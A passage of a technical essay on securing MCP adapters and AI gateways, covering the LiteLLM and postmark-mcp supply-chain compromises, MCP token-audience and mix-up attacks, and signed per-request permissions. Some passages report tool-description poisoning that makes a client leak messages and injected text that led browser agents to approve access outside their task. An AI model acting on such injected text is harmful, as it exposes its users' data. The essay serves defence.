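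The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then encrypted them and sent them to addresses that looked related to LiteLLM or a security company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware also targeted Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. If the infected container held a Kubernetes access token, the malware read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install itself on every machine.

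In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to their automated release system. The system ran a security scanner called Trivy and always fetched the latest version, which was compromised at the time. All the steps of the release system shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM as environment variables, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

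Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had discovered an earlier intrusion and replaced its credentials over several days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attackers could have used a still-valid token to collect the new credentials.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the compromise. The startup file launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how this filled an engineer's laptop with 11,000 processes. LiteLLM was on his laptop only because an MCP plugin in his code editor depended on it. The plugin had fetched the new version six minutes after its release. The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58 UTC, 79 minutes after the first upload.

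Accounts of how long the malicious packages were available conflict. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch at first reported 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, though download counts don't measure the number of victims. PyPI's time is more credible because PyPI runs the registry, and because the engineer downloaded the malicious package again at 11:58 to confirm his finding. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure could have wrongly decided that it had nothing to check.

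There is evidence that this compromise caused harm. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports that the extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including identity documents.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). A domain's presence in the archive suggests that attackers obtained some data connected with that company, but not that they used the data to break in. Ofonagoro (2026) accordingly writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases "may have exposed" credentials.

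### A build file that exposed thousands of hosted adapters

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers, so users don't have to run their own. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds the server from it and runs it on the cloud platform fly.io. A configuration file in the repository specifies which folder Smithery uses for the build.

In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery didn't check whether the folder named in a configuration file was inside the repository. They submitted a file that pointed outside it, and Smithery's build machine copied its own user's home directory into a build whose instructions the researchers had written. The file's format was valid, so this was a crafted request, and a check that only required text in the path field would have accepted it. Smithery could have stopped it by resolving the path to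 its canonical form and rejecting any location outside the repository.

The home directory contained a token for storing finished builds on fly.io. Fly.io uses the same type of token to control machines, and this one allowed both. It gave the researchers access to 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service. They ran a harmless command with full administrator rights on one machine. They also recorded incoming traffic on a hosted server, and that traffic included a customer's API key.

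One submission could compromise thousands of adapters, even those with no flaws of their own, because it exposed the credential that controlled them all. If the shop's refund adapter had been among them, an attacker could have collected the payment credential or changed the adapter's replies while the shop's gateway kept sending approved requests to the usual address.

The researchers found the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June, once they had a complete attack. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October, without saying how long the flaw had existed before June.

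GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw, but it doesn't say which records were searched. It writes in its opening summary that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", but the researchers demonstrated only that they could control those servers, not that anything had been stolen from them. The known harm is limited to what the researchers accessed.

### How five defences would have performed

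The table compares the effects of five common defences on these attacks.

| Defence | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Smithery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on an earlier version | Stops the harmful update | Stops the harmful update | No effect on a server someone else runs |
| Checking signatures | No effect, since the publisher can sign | Can expose an upload from outside the release system | No effect on commands run on a live server |
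| Separate processes | No effect on the emails | Protects the gateway's other secrets | Token overrides the separation |
| Narrow credentials | Little effect | Reduces what a thief can do | Prevents direct control of the machines |
| Limits on outgoing connections | No effect, since copies leave through Postmark | Blocks the transfer of secrets | Blocks one way out |

### Pinning versions and waiting before updates

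A lock file pins each of a program's packages to an exact version and records its hash, so the installer refuses a file with different contents. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a proper lock file.

LiteLLM says the March attack did not affect users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway in a container, because the image used pinned versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each time.

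FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that the version limits of 88 percent would have allowed the malicious versions. A package's author may use a lock file during development, but that file doesn't control what other people receive when they install the package. The shop therefore has to pin both its adapter and all the packages the adapter brings in, which can be many. The plugin that infected FutureSearch's laptop installed 77 packages.

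Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the hidden recipient. But a company that first installed the adapter on 18 September and pinned the current version would have pinned the malicious one. Pinning keeps whichever version a company chose, so its protection depends on how well the company reviewed that version first.

Hosted adapters are harder to pin to a version because the customer has only an address. Smithery's customers could not have pinned the code running behind that address, and an attacker with the fly.io token could run commands on a server without releasing a new version.

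PyPI also recommends a waiting period, during which the installer ignores releases less than, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI removed from circulation within hours, but not postmark-mcp, because Koi published its warning eight days after the release. A longer wait would catch more attacks but also delay security fixes. The n8n flaw had a public exploit on the day it was disclosed, so operators need a way to make exceptions for urgent updates.

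A waiting period works only if someone examines the package during it, which is another difficulty if everybody waits. FutureSearch discovered the attack because its editor installed the package almost immediately. Detection doesn't depend entirely on early installs, though, because PyPI works with security researchers who scan new releases.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

A publisher signs a release with a private key, and users check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show what the code does.

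The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as version 1.0.15, and every check would have passed. A signature might have helped users recognise an imitation if they had known Postmark's real key and required it. But Postmark had no npm release of its own to compare, so users would have had to notice that no official package existed.

Signatures are more useful when an attacker has stolen only the right to upload. In March, the malicious LiteLLM packages went straight to PyPI, with no matching release on GitHub. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a project's release system gets a short-lived credential for each upload instead of keeping a permanent one, and it can also attach a signed record of where the package came from. The March uploads bypassed the release system, so a user who required such a record would have refused them.

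FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishers "would have prevented this", because the attackers would have had to compromise the release system rather than just steal a token. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised the release system. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

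Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the compromise to a file LiteLLM accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to reach the tool and gain access to LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

The release process required approval, but the attacker had access to several engineers' accounts. Help Net Security says that the attacker changed and started the release from one account, approved it from another and used a third to delete the records. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, also says that stolen GitHub tokens were used to push and approve the release. Requiring approval from a second account protects against one stolen account, but it doesn't prove that a second person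 looked at the code. A release system could require the approver to confirm each release with a physical security key, so that a stolen token alone would not be enough.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and Martin reports about 49,000 downloads. This time the official Docker images were also infected. The labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half hours, so anyone who fetched an image by either label during that time could have received it. Attackers began testing stolen cloud credentials within hours, but by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

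The build records for the Docker image listed the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real one is "BerriAI/litellm". A user who checked the source as well as the signature could have refused the image. This check is worth doing, though an attacker who controls the release system may not repeat the mistake.

To protect itself against a malicious publisher, the shop needs someone other than the publisher to examine the code. The shop could compare each new adapter version with the last, build the approved version itself and sign the result with its own key. The signature would then record the shop's review instead of the publisher's assurance. A reviewer can easily spot one added line in a small email adapter, but most companies can't realistically review 77 packages at every update. That is a good reason to prefer adapters with few dependencies.

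### Separate processes and narrower credentials

If the gateway ran LiteLLM in an isolated process that held only the model providers' keys, the malware could still steal those keys, but not the payment credential or the gateway's policy files.

The two processes must also use separate Python installations, because LiteLLM version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran in every process using the same installation, including programs that never loaded LiteLLM. The LiteLLM process must not hold a Kubernetes token with access to the cluster's secrets, or the malware could use it to collect the gateway's credentials.

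Running postmark-mcp in a separate process would not have protected the shop's email. MCP servers normally run that way already, and this one misused only the email access it had been installed to use. A narrower credential could have prevented other damage, such as changes to the account's settings, but it would have done little to protect the email, because sending email was the adapter's job.

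Smithery's customers already had separate machines for their servers, but the fly.io token gave control over all of them. A token that could only store builds would have kept an attacker from controlling the machines directly, but it might still have let them replace a stored build and wait for Smithery to run it. It would be better to keep the token off the machine that processes strangers' build files and have a separate service store the results.

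LiteLLM's release system had the same weakness in March, because a scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing passwords. In response, Dholakia and Jaff planned to use short-lived credentials and separate environments for tests, scans and publishing. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers still connect to the services behind them with permanent API keys, which a thief can use until someone revokes them.

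Exposed credentials have to be revoked promptly and completely. Aqua was slow to replace its credentials, which may have given attackers the access that led to LiteLLM's March compromise. LiteLLM failed to revoke one exposed key, which led to its October compromise. Deleting a malicious package or a leaked file does not disable the secrets that attackers have already copied.

### Limits on outgoing connections

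An operator can limit each adapter to a list of approved network addresses. For LiteLLM, the list would contain the model providers the company uses. The March malware would still have run and gathered secrets, but it could not have sent them to the attackers' addresses. The operator has to list exact addresses, because `models.litellm.cloud` could easily pass for a legitimate LiteLLM address. The same limits have to apply where developers install and build software, because version 1.82.8 could run before anyone started the gateway.

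Some adapters need broader access. *MCP Horror Stories*, an article by the vendor Docker, cites research in which 33 percent of the MCP servers examined would fetch any web address. A list of allowed addresses would break a tool meant to read arbitrary web pages, but the operator can still deny such a tool access to valuable credentials and private data.

At Smithery, the researchers' build instructions sent the contents of the home directory to an outside server. Blocking outside connections during builds would have stopped that transfer, although builds usually need to download packages. The attacker could probably still have stolen the files, because copies could have remained in the finished build. Smithery would then run that build as the attacker's MCP server, which could return the files in response to a tool call.

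For postmark-mcp, the list would have contained only Postmark's address, and the attack would still have worked. The adapter asked Postmark to send the extra copy, so it never had to contact the publisher's server. To stop this, the control plane would have to compare the recipients in the request that leaves the adapter with those in the request it approved. A small proxy between the adapter and Postmark could do that. The proxy, rather than the adapter, should also hold the Postmark credential, because an adapter with the credential could try to send email by another route.

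## MCP's rules for keeping one service's tokens from another

Clients send an adapter a token with every request, so an attacker who takes over the adapter receives valid tokens. Most of MCP's authorization rules are meant to make those tokens useless at any other service. The protocol had no such rules at launch, and its maintainers added them over the next 20 months. The table follows the changelogs published with the protocol's revisions.

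| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Launch, with no authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on the login standard OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the adapter that a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address they control |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login server sent a reply |

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey for the security company Astrix, writes that MCP's launch specification didn't mention where adapters should store credentials. Almost all the sample adapters used long-lived secrets, such as GitHub access tokens or database passwords. The maintainers later corrected the samples, but thousands of developers had already followed the originals.

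Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and the rules in its *Authorization* (2026) cover only adapters that clients reach over HTTP. An adapter that runs locally over stdio should take its credentials from its environment instead. The checks below would therefore not apply to an email adapter that a developer installs from npm and runs locally over stdio.

### How a client gets a token

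Suppose the online shop's support agent needs the refund adapter. The client sends a request without a token. The adapter rejects it and responds with the location of the adapter's description. This description names the authorization server, which handles login and issues tokens for the adapter. The client opens the login page in a browser, where the user logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code. The client exchanges this code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

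The authorization code passes through the browser, where an attacker may intercept it. The client therefore generates a secret, sends only a hash of it with the login request, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. An attacker who has only the code can't redeem it. This technique is called PKCE, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to refuse any login server that doesn't support it.

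### A token used at the wrong adapter

The shop's parcel-tracking adapter and its refund adapter may both accept tokens from the same login server. An attacker who takes over the parcel adapter receives the support agent's token the next time the agent asks about a delivery. The attacker then sends that token to the refund adapter with a request for a 40-euro refund. The refund adapter will pay if it checks only that the token is genuine and current and belongs to an agent that may issue refunds.

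To prevent this, the login server records in each token the one service that should accept it, called the token's audience. The client names the adapter it will use in a field called `resource`, both when it opens the login page and when it redeems the code. Every adapter must reject tokens issued for another. In the example, the refund adapter would find the parcel adapter's address in the token and refuse the request.

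The audience check works against a compromised adapter because the uncompromised adapter receiving the token performs it. A compromised parcel adapter can skip its own check, but that doesn't help the attacker use its tokens at the refund adapter. According to the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, the `resource` field is there "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". This is slightly wrong, because malicious servers still obtain tokens but can't use them elsewhere.

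This protection also depends on the login server supporting `resource`. Clients must send the field either way, but a login server that ignores it may issue tokens without a usable audience. Adapters should refuse these tokens unless they can confirm in some other way that the tokens were meant for them. Until somebody upgrades the login server, a developer may be tempted to turn the check off.

The address must also identify a single adapter. If the shop runs both adapters on one host and its clients request tokens for the whole host, each adapter's tokens will work at the other. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that clients give the most specific address they can, including the path.

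### A token passed on to the service behind the adapter

The refund adapter has to log in to the payment service, and the easiest way is to forward the token it received from the client. MCP calls this token passthrough and forbids it. It works only if one of the two skips the audience check, so that either the payment service accepts tokens issued for the adapter or the adapter accepts tokens issued for the payment service.

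Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a client with a token that works at the payment service can call that service directly and avoid any limits the adapter applies. It also warns that the payment service's logs may show the wrong sender for requests, which makes an incident harder to investigate, and that someone with a stolen token can use the adapter as a relay to get data out.

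Under MCP's rule, the adapter acts as a client of the payment service and gets a separate token from that service's login server. He and Yu's credential broker makes a similar exchange inside the control plane.

Because of the ban, the adapter needs its own payment credential, possibly one that covers all of the shop's customers. An adapter that forwarded tokens would have had access only to the ones passing through it, so the ban makes the adapter a more valuable target. The ban is still worthwhile because it keeps the agent from holding a token for the payment service. A compromised adapter can ignore the ban and forward the agent's token, in which case the payment service's audience check has to reject it.

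### A login code sent to the wrong server

A client that uses many adapters may deal with many login servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of these servers tries to collect codes issued by another. Suppose someone at the shop connects the client to a malicious adapter whose login server belongs to the attacker. The client opens the attacker's login page, which redirects the browser to the shop's real login server. The user sees a familiar page and logs in.

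The real server sends a code to the client, which forwards it to the attacker's server because the client started this login there. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the client sends its PKCE secret with the code. The attacker can then exchange both at the real server for a token for the refund adapter.

Since July 2026, clients have had to record the login server's identity (its issuer) before they open the browser. Login servers should include their issuer in the reply's `iss` field, and the client must compare the two before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the client recorded the issuer of the attacker's server, but the reply contains the issuer of the shop's server, so the client discards the code.

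The rules leave a gap when the reply has no issuer. The client rejects such a reply only if the login server's published description specifies that replies include one. In a mix-up attack, the attacker supplies that description and will leave this out. The client is therefore protected only if the honest server includes its issuer, which MCP recommends but doesn't require. The maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

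The comparison must be exact, including letter case and any trailing slash. It also depends on the client having recorded the correct issuer. A client that copied the issuer from an unchecked source could compare two values that the attacker chose.

The same revision requires clients to store their own login credentials separately for each issuer and never use one issuer's credentials at another. Without this rule, a compromised adapter could announce a new login server, and the client might send it the credentials for the old one. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes are meant to make it less likely that a service accepts something issued in a different trust context.

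### The confused deputy in MCP's own example

An attacker may not need to steal a token if they can get a confused deputy to act for them. The term comes from a 1988 article by Hardy, which *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) cites.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem formally. There is a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*), where

(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*),

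and *D* exercises the privilege as a consequence of a request from *U*. In the classic example, a compiler may write to a system folder because it keeps usage statistics there. A user asks it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user had no permission to change that file.

MCP's example is a proxy, an adapter that connects many AI applications to one outside service. Suppose the shop's proxy connects its employees' applications to an accounting service. The accounting service identifies the proxy by a single fixed client ID, whichever application sent the request. The proxy lets any application register itself. When an employee logs in and approves the access, the accounting service sets a cookie in the browser so that the employee won't have to approve that ID again.

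An attacker registers an application with the proxy, gives their own server as the address for login codes, and sends the employee a link that starts a login. When the employee clicks it, the accounting service recognises the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy then sends a code to the attacker's server. The attacker exchanges the code for a token, which lets them read the accounts as the employee.

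PKCE doesn't help here either, because the attacker started the login and made up the secret. Nor does checking that the code goes to the registered address, because the attacker registered that address. The employee approved access for the proxy, but the proxy used that approval for an application the employee had never seen.

The proxy therefore has to ask for consent itself, for each user and each application, before it sends anyone to the accounting service. MCP requires the proxy's consent page to show the application's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. The address is more useful than the name because an attacker can choose any name. Consent also has to come from someone who understands the request. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), injected text led browser agents to approve access not mentioned in their task.

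In July 2026, MCP deprecated self-registration in favour of a method it had introduced in November 2025, in which the client's ID is the web address of a document that describes the client and lists where its login codes may go. An attacker can still publish such a document, but the login server can choose to accept documents only from domains it trusts. The protection is weaker for programs that receive codes at a `localhost` address on a user's own machine, because another program there could impersonate them. Proxies that still support self-registration remain vulnerable to the original attack.

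A proxy can make a similar mistake with the handles that replaced MCP's sessions. An adapter that needs to remember a shopping cart between requests now gives the client a handle, such as a cart number, and the client sends it back as an ordinary argument. If the adapter accepts the handle from anyone, another user who guesses it can change the cart. The adapter has to store each handle's owner and check that it matches the user in the verified token.

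### How many adapters use these rules

Skverer's survey of adapters found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

These numbers are rough. Skverer collected 5,205 repositories and used a language model to read their README files. About 30% of the repositories he downloaded did not contain a real adapter, so the "5,200 servers" in the survey's title were probably fewer than 4,000. The model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%, about three times the share it identified as using OAuth. Astrix also sells software for managing such credentials.

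The survey mostly describes how adapters log in to the services behind them. Adapter developers can't always use OAuth for this, because some services don't support it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives this as the reason many MCP tools ask users for a permanent key.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied the credentials that adapters require from clients. Of the 7,973 live adapters they found on the internet, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. The OAuth share is much higher than Skverer's, but the two studies measured different things, so the difference isn't evidence that OAuth use grew.

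Most of the open adapters that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One exposed a company's internal customer database, letting anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 just over a week later, as Censys' new scanner covered more of the internet. In the April data, 11,379 services listed at least one tool for the scanner. About 90 listed a tool with a name like `run_command`, and nine appeared to process payments. Censys never called any of these tools, so its figures don't measure how many services would carry out a stranger's request.

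Adapters can implement OAuth incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth adapters in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Of these adapters, 96.6% had flaws in how they registered clients, and 81 stood between clients and another service, as the proxy in MCP's example does. The researchers could only test adapters that let clients register themselves and that outsiders could use, so the sample excludes company systems with strict access controls.

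In September 2026, the login company WorkOS wrote that developers still widely omit both the `resource` field and the audience check. By then, MCP had required clients to send the field for 15 months.

### What a correctly issued token still allows

Even if every client and adapter follows these rules, a compromised adapter can misuse the credentials it is supposed to have. Postmark-mcp, for example, copied its publisher on emails it had permission to send, and no token went to the wrong service.

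The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes two more examples. In one, a user's client was connected to a trusted adapter for WhatsApp and to a malicious adapter. The malicious adapter showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it. After its second use, it switched to a description that led the client to reveal WhatsApp messages. An audience check wouldn't have prevented this, because the client used the right token with the right adapter.

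The other example is GitHub's MCP server, where users gave tools general permission to act for them, so the tools could read private code and publish it in public repositories. Narrower permission could have prevented this, as long as no single token allowed both.

The NSA warns that an approved adapter can change what it does without triggering a new review. It also criticises MCP for leaving authentication optional. Its guidance predates MCP's July revision, which resolved neither problem. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* calls the July changes worthwhile but notes that they leave agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit to the operator.

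### Short lifetimes and narrow scopes

An adapter handles two credentials, the token it receives from the client and the one it uses at the service behind it. The usual advice is to give both short lifetimes and narrow scopes, but these limits affect each credential differently.

Scopes on the client's token limit what the agent, or someone who has stolen its token, can ask the adapter to do. They don't restrain a compromised adapter, because the adapter itself enforces them. Only the credential the adapter uses for the payment service can limit what a compromised adapter does there. If that credential permits refunds up to 100 euros and nothing else, the payment service will refuse a larger refund whatever the adapter's code does.

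MCP recommends that clients start with few scopes and request more when needed. If a token lacks a scope, the adapter tells the client which scopes the operation requires, and the client can ask the login server for a new token. A compromised adapter could use this to request more scopes than it needs. Users who see frequent requests may stop reading them, so the login server needs its own limit on the scopes each adapter can receive.

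A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a copied token. It does little against an attacker who still controls the adapter, because new tokens keep arriving with new requests. Once the operator has removed the attacker, copied tokens that expire in ten minutes soon stop working, unlike the key that LiteLLM failed to revoke.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them. The NSA also says that MCP doesn't specify how to refresh tokens, revoke them or prevent their reuse. That is a little too harsh for the July 2026 rules, which require login servers to regularly replace refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret. A refresh token lets a client get new access tokens without another login.

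### Tokens bound to a key

All the tokens described so far are bearer tokens, like the one attackers could steal from the OpenClaw gateway. OAuth can also bind a token to a private key, the usual remedy mentioned in OpenClaw's case. The login server puts a fingerprint of the client's public key in the token. The client then proves it holds the private key, either with a certificate when it connects or, in a method called DPoP, with a signature on each request. MCP's list of the standards it builds on includes neither method.

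A key-bound token would add a second defence in the parcel-tracking example. The compromised adapter would have the agent's token but not its private key, so the refund adapter could refuse the request even if it failed to check the audience. The refund adapter would still have to check the signature, and a developer who forgets the audience check may also forget the signature check.

Binding gives less protection to the adapter's own payment credential, because an attacker who controls the adapter can normally also use its private key. If the key is in separate hardware, the attacker can't copy it for use elsewhere, but can still use the hardware to sign requests while they control the adapter.

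DPoP's signature covers the request's method and address but not its body, so a compromised program in the middle could change a refund of 40 euros to 4,000 without invalidating the signature. The NSA recommends signing the MCP message itself, with an expiry time and protection against repeats, which would let the refund adapter detect the change. But a compromised adapter can still sign its own false replies, and signing doesn't establish that anyone approved the refund. Single-use grants are meant to establish that approval.

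### Attesting the running software

Authentication can show that an adapter has the right key and address, but an attacker who alters the adapter's code keeps both. Remote attestation tries to establish which software the adapter is running. A security chip or a protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash together with a random number from the control plane so that an attacker can't replay an old answer. The control plane compares the hash with the version it approved and releases the payment credential only if they match.

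If the shop had approved an earlier LiteLLM version, a container with a malicious version would have failed this check. The malware could still have run and stolen anything else it could reach, but it wouldn't have received the payment credential.

A matching hash, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the code is safe. It also usually reflects only the software as it was at startup. The researchers who took control of Smithery's machines could run commands on adapters that were already running, which might not have changed the hash.

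Attestation is harder for hosted adapters, because the hosting company has to run suitable hardware and give customers a hash they can match to code they have reviewed. MCP doesn't require attestation. Its security rules mention it only as a check that login servers may demand from clients that use `localhost` addresses, so an operator who wants it for adapters has to build it into the control plane.

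## Signed permission for one exact request in Faramesh and KedgeFlow

A token that permits refunds covers a whole class of requests. The online shop's agent can use it for order A-1042 today and another order tomorrow, and the token doesn't record whether anybody approved either refund. Two research designs from 2026 instead tie each permission to the exact contents of one request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control plane that signs a separate decision for each action. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) issues a grant, which is a signed, limited permission for a specified action that the agent can use only once.

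Both designs need to define when two requests count as the same, and they define it differently.

### How Faramesh reaches a decision

Fatmi calls the agent's request an intent, *I*. The control plane processes it in three steps:

*A* = Canon(*I*)

*h* = H(*A*)

*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*)

Canon reduces the intent to its canonical form, *A*, which contains the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and an estimate of how much the action could affect. *A* leaves out the agent's reasons for acting. H hashes *A* to produce *h*. Eval then applies the policy, *P*, in the current state, *S*, which might include how much the agent has already refunded today. The decision, *d*, is permit, defer or deny.

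Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to 100 euros and requires approval for larger ones. A 40-euro refund gets a permit, and a 400-euro refund gets a deferral. The agent that answers product questions isn't allowed to issue refunds, so it gets a denial. A permit is a signed message that contains the hash *h* and can include an expiry time. The program that carries out the action, here the shop's refund adapter, must refuse any request that doesn't come with a permit for the same hash.

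The adapter has to compute the hash itself from the request it is about to carry out. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could send the permit for a 40-euro refund with a request for 4,000 euros. The adapter and the control plane also need the same version of Canon. Otherwise they could interpret the same request differently, as happens when a request's headers and body conflict.

Elsewhere in the paper, Fatmi calls the adapter's check useful but not required, as long as the control plane releases credentials only after a permit and limits them to the approved action. Those conditions would be enough if the payment service issued a credential for exactly one refund of 40 euros on order A-1042. If the credential allowed more, the shop would need the adapter's check to catch a changed amount.

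A deferred request waits, usually for a person. If the person approves it, the control plane adds the approval to *S* and runs Eval again before permitting the action. A refund that a manager approves at noon will therefore still fail if the shop tightened its policy at eleven.

Eval always gives the same decision for the same action, policy and state, so an investigator can re-run an old decision, or test how a new policy would have treated the same action, without running the agent again. The log stores the hashes of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision and the hash of the previous log entry. The operator also has to keep the full action and state, because nobody can recover a refund request from its hash, although the paper claims at one point that a re-run needs only the log entry.

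### Denial when something fails

If the control plane crashes, times out or can't find the policy, the action doesn't run. In Fatmi's test of timeouts and an emergency stop, all 200 requests ended in denial or deferral. According to the project's documentation, Faramesh (2026), the control plane also denies the request if it can't write its decision to the log.

This is the right default for a system that moves money, but it lets anyone who can crash or overload the control plane with malformed requests stop every agent that depends on it. Fatmi lists flooding among the attacker's aims, but the paper's security argument covers only bypassing the control plane, rewording requests to evade its rules, and forging its records. A gateway in front of Faramesh would still need size limits, rate limits and strict parsing.

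### Which differences between requests matter

Fatmi illustrates canonical form with three versions of a request to send an email. The first has a recipient, the subject "hi" and the body "ok". The second has the same fields in a different order. The third adds an empty metadata field and a space after "ok". Faramesh reduces all three to the same canonical form, so they have the same hash.

Ignoring the order of fields is safe because the order has no meaning in JSON. The space, however, changes the text of the message body. Ignoring it hardly matters at the end of a short email, but the same rule would treat two different passwords, or two different Linux file names, as the same. In Markdown, a common text format, two spaces at the end of a line can create a line break. The design therefore has to define which differences matter for each field of each tool, and the email example shows a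 result without giving that definition.

If Canon treats equivalent requests as different, an attacker can get around a rule by rewording the request. For example, a rule that blocks deployments to "production" would miss "prod". Faramesh handles this with a table of aliases, which also treats "billing" and "svc_billing" as one service. If Canon treats different requests as equivalent, a permit for one also works for the other. This error is more dangerous because the control plane's signature then covers a request that nobody evaluated. For example, if the company later created a separate service called "svc_billing" and forgot to update the table, a permit for "billing" could also work for the new service.

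The design requires Canon to avoid both errors, but the reported tests mostly check for the first. In one test, 10,000 runs produced a single hash. For the evaluation, Fatmi specifies requests altered with reordered fields, synonyms and irrelevant additions, all chosen to leave the intended effect unchanged. In another test, the executor refused 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new request, so Canon evidently distinguishes some requests, but the paper doesn't report how similar the old and new requests were. A harder test would use pairs of requests that look almost the same but have different effects, such as requests whose account numbers differ only in a leading zero.

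Having the adapter execute *A* is safer than having it execute the original request, because the original contains details that Canon removed before the control plane made its decision. With *A*, the adapter acts on exactly what the control plane judged, though the recipient gets an email without the space.

KedgeFlow does not try to recognise equivalent wording. It uses a restricted version of RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes the order of fields and the way JSON is written but keeps every character of the text. "ok" and "ok " therefore have different hashes, as do two ways of encoding the letter "é". The gateway also refuses numbers with decimal points or exponents, so the shop would again have to write amounts in cents or as text.

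Exact comparison is safer for recognising an approved request. At worst, an agent that adds a space has to ask for another grant. But if a policy blocks only one spelling of "production", exact comparison doesn't stop an agent from using another. KedgeFlow addresses this with a registry that defines the allowed actions, their arguments and how to identify each resource. A control plane could also apply its prohibitions to a version of the request that merges synonyms, and then sign the exact request.

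### From proposal to outcome in KedgeFlow

A request passes through six steps in He and Yu's design:

1. **Proposal.** The agent's side fixes the user, the calling program, the action, its arguments and the resource. A server that somebody deletes and recreates under the same name counts as a new resource.
2. **Admission.** A controller checks the proposal against the policy and supporting evidence, such as a human review or monitoring data. If evidence is missing, the controller asks for more. If the proposal violates the policy, the controller denies it.
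3. **Signed grant.** A separate authority signs a grant for the admitted request. The grant names the gateway that may accept it, its expiry time and an allowance for one use.
4. **Claim.** The gateway authenticates the caller, compares the request with the grant, and marks the allowance as used in a shared database.
5. **Dispatch.** The gateway obtains a credential for the target service and checks that the policy hasn't changed. The adapter then sends the request.
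6. **Recorded outcome.** The gateway records the result, or records that it doesn't know the result.

A tool response that contains "approved=true" doesn't count as evidence in the admission step, because an attacker may have written it. Evidence has to come from a source that the controller can authenticate independently, though even a signed statement from such a source may be wrong.

The gateway marks the permission as used before it contacts the target. If the gateway then fails to get a credential, the agent has lost its permission without causing any change. Marking the permission as used only after a successful refund would be worse, because another request could use the same permission in the meantime.

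He and Yu state the resulting guarantee formally. In slightly simplified notation, every request sent through the gateway satisfies

Issued ∧ Exact ∧ Claimed ∧ Authorized ∧ Dispatched, with claim ≺ authorization ≺ dispatch,

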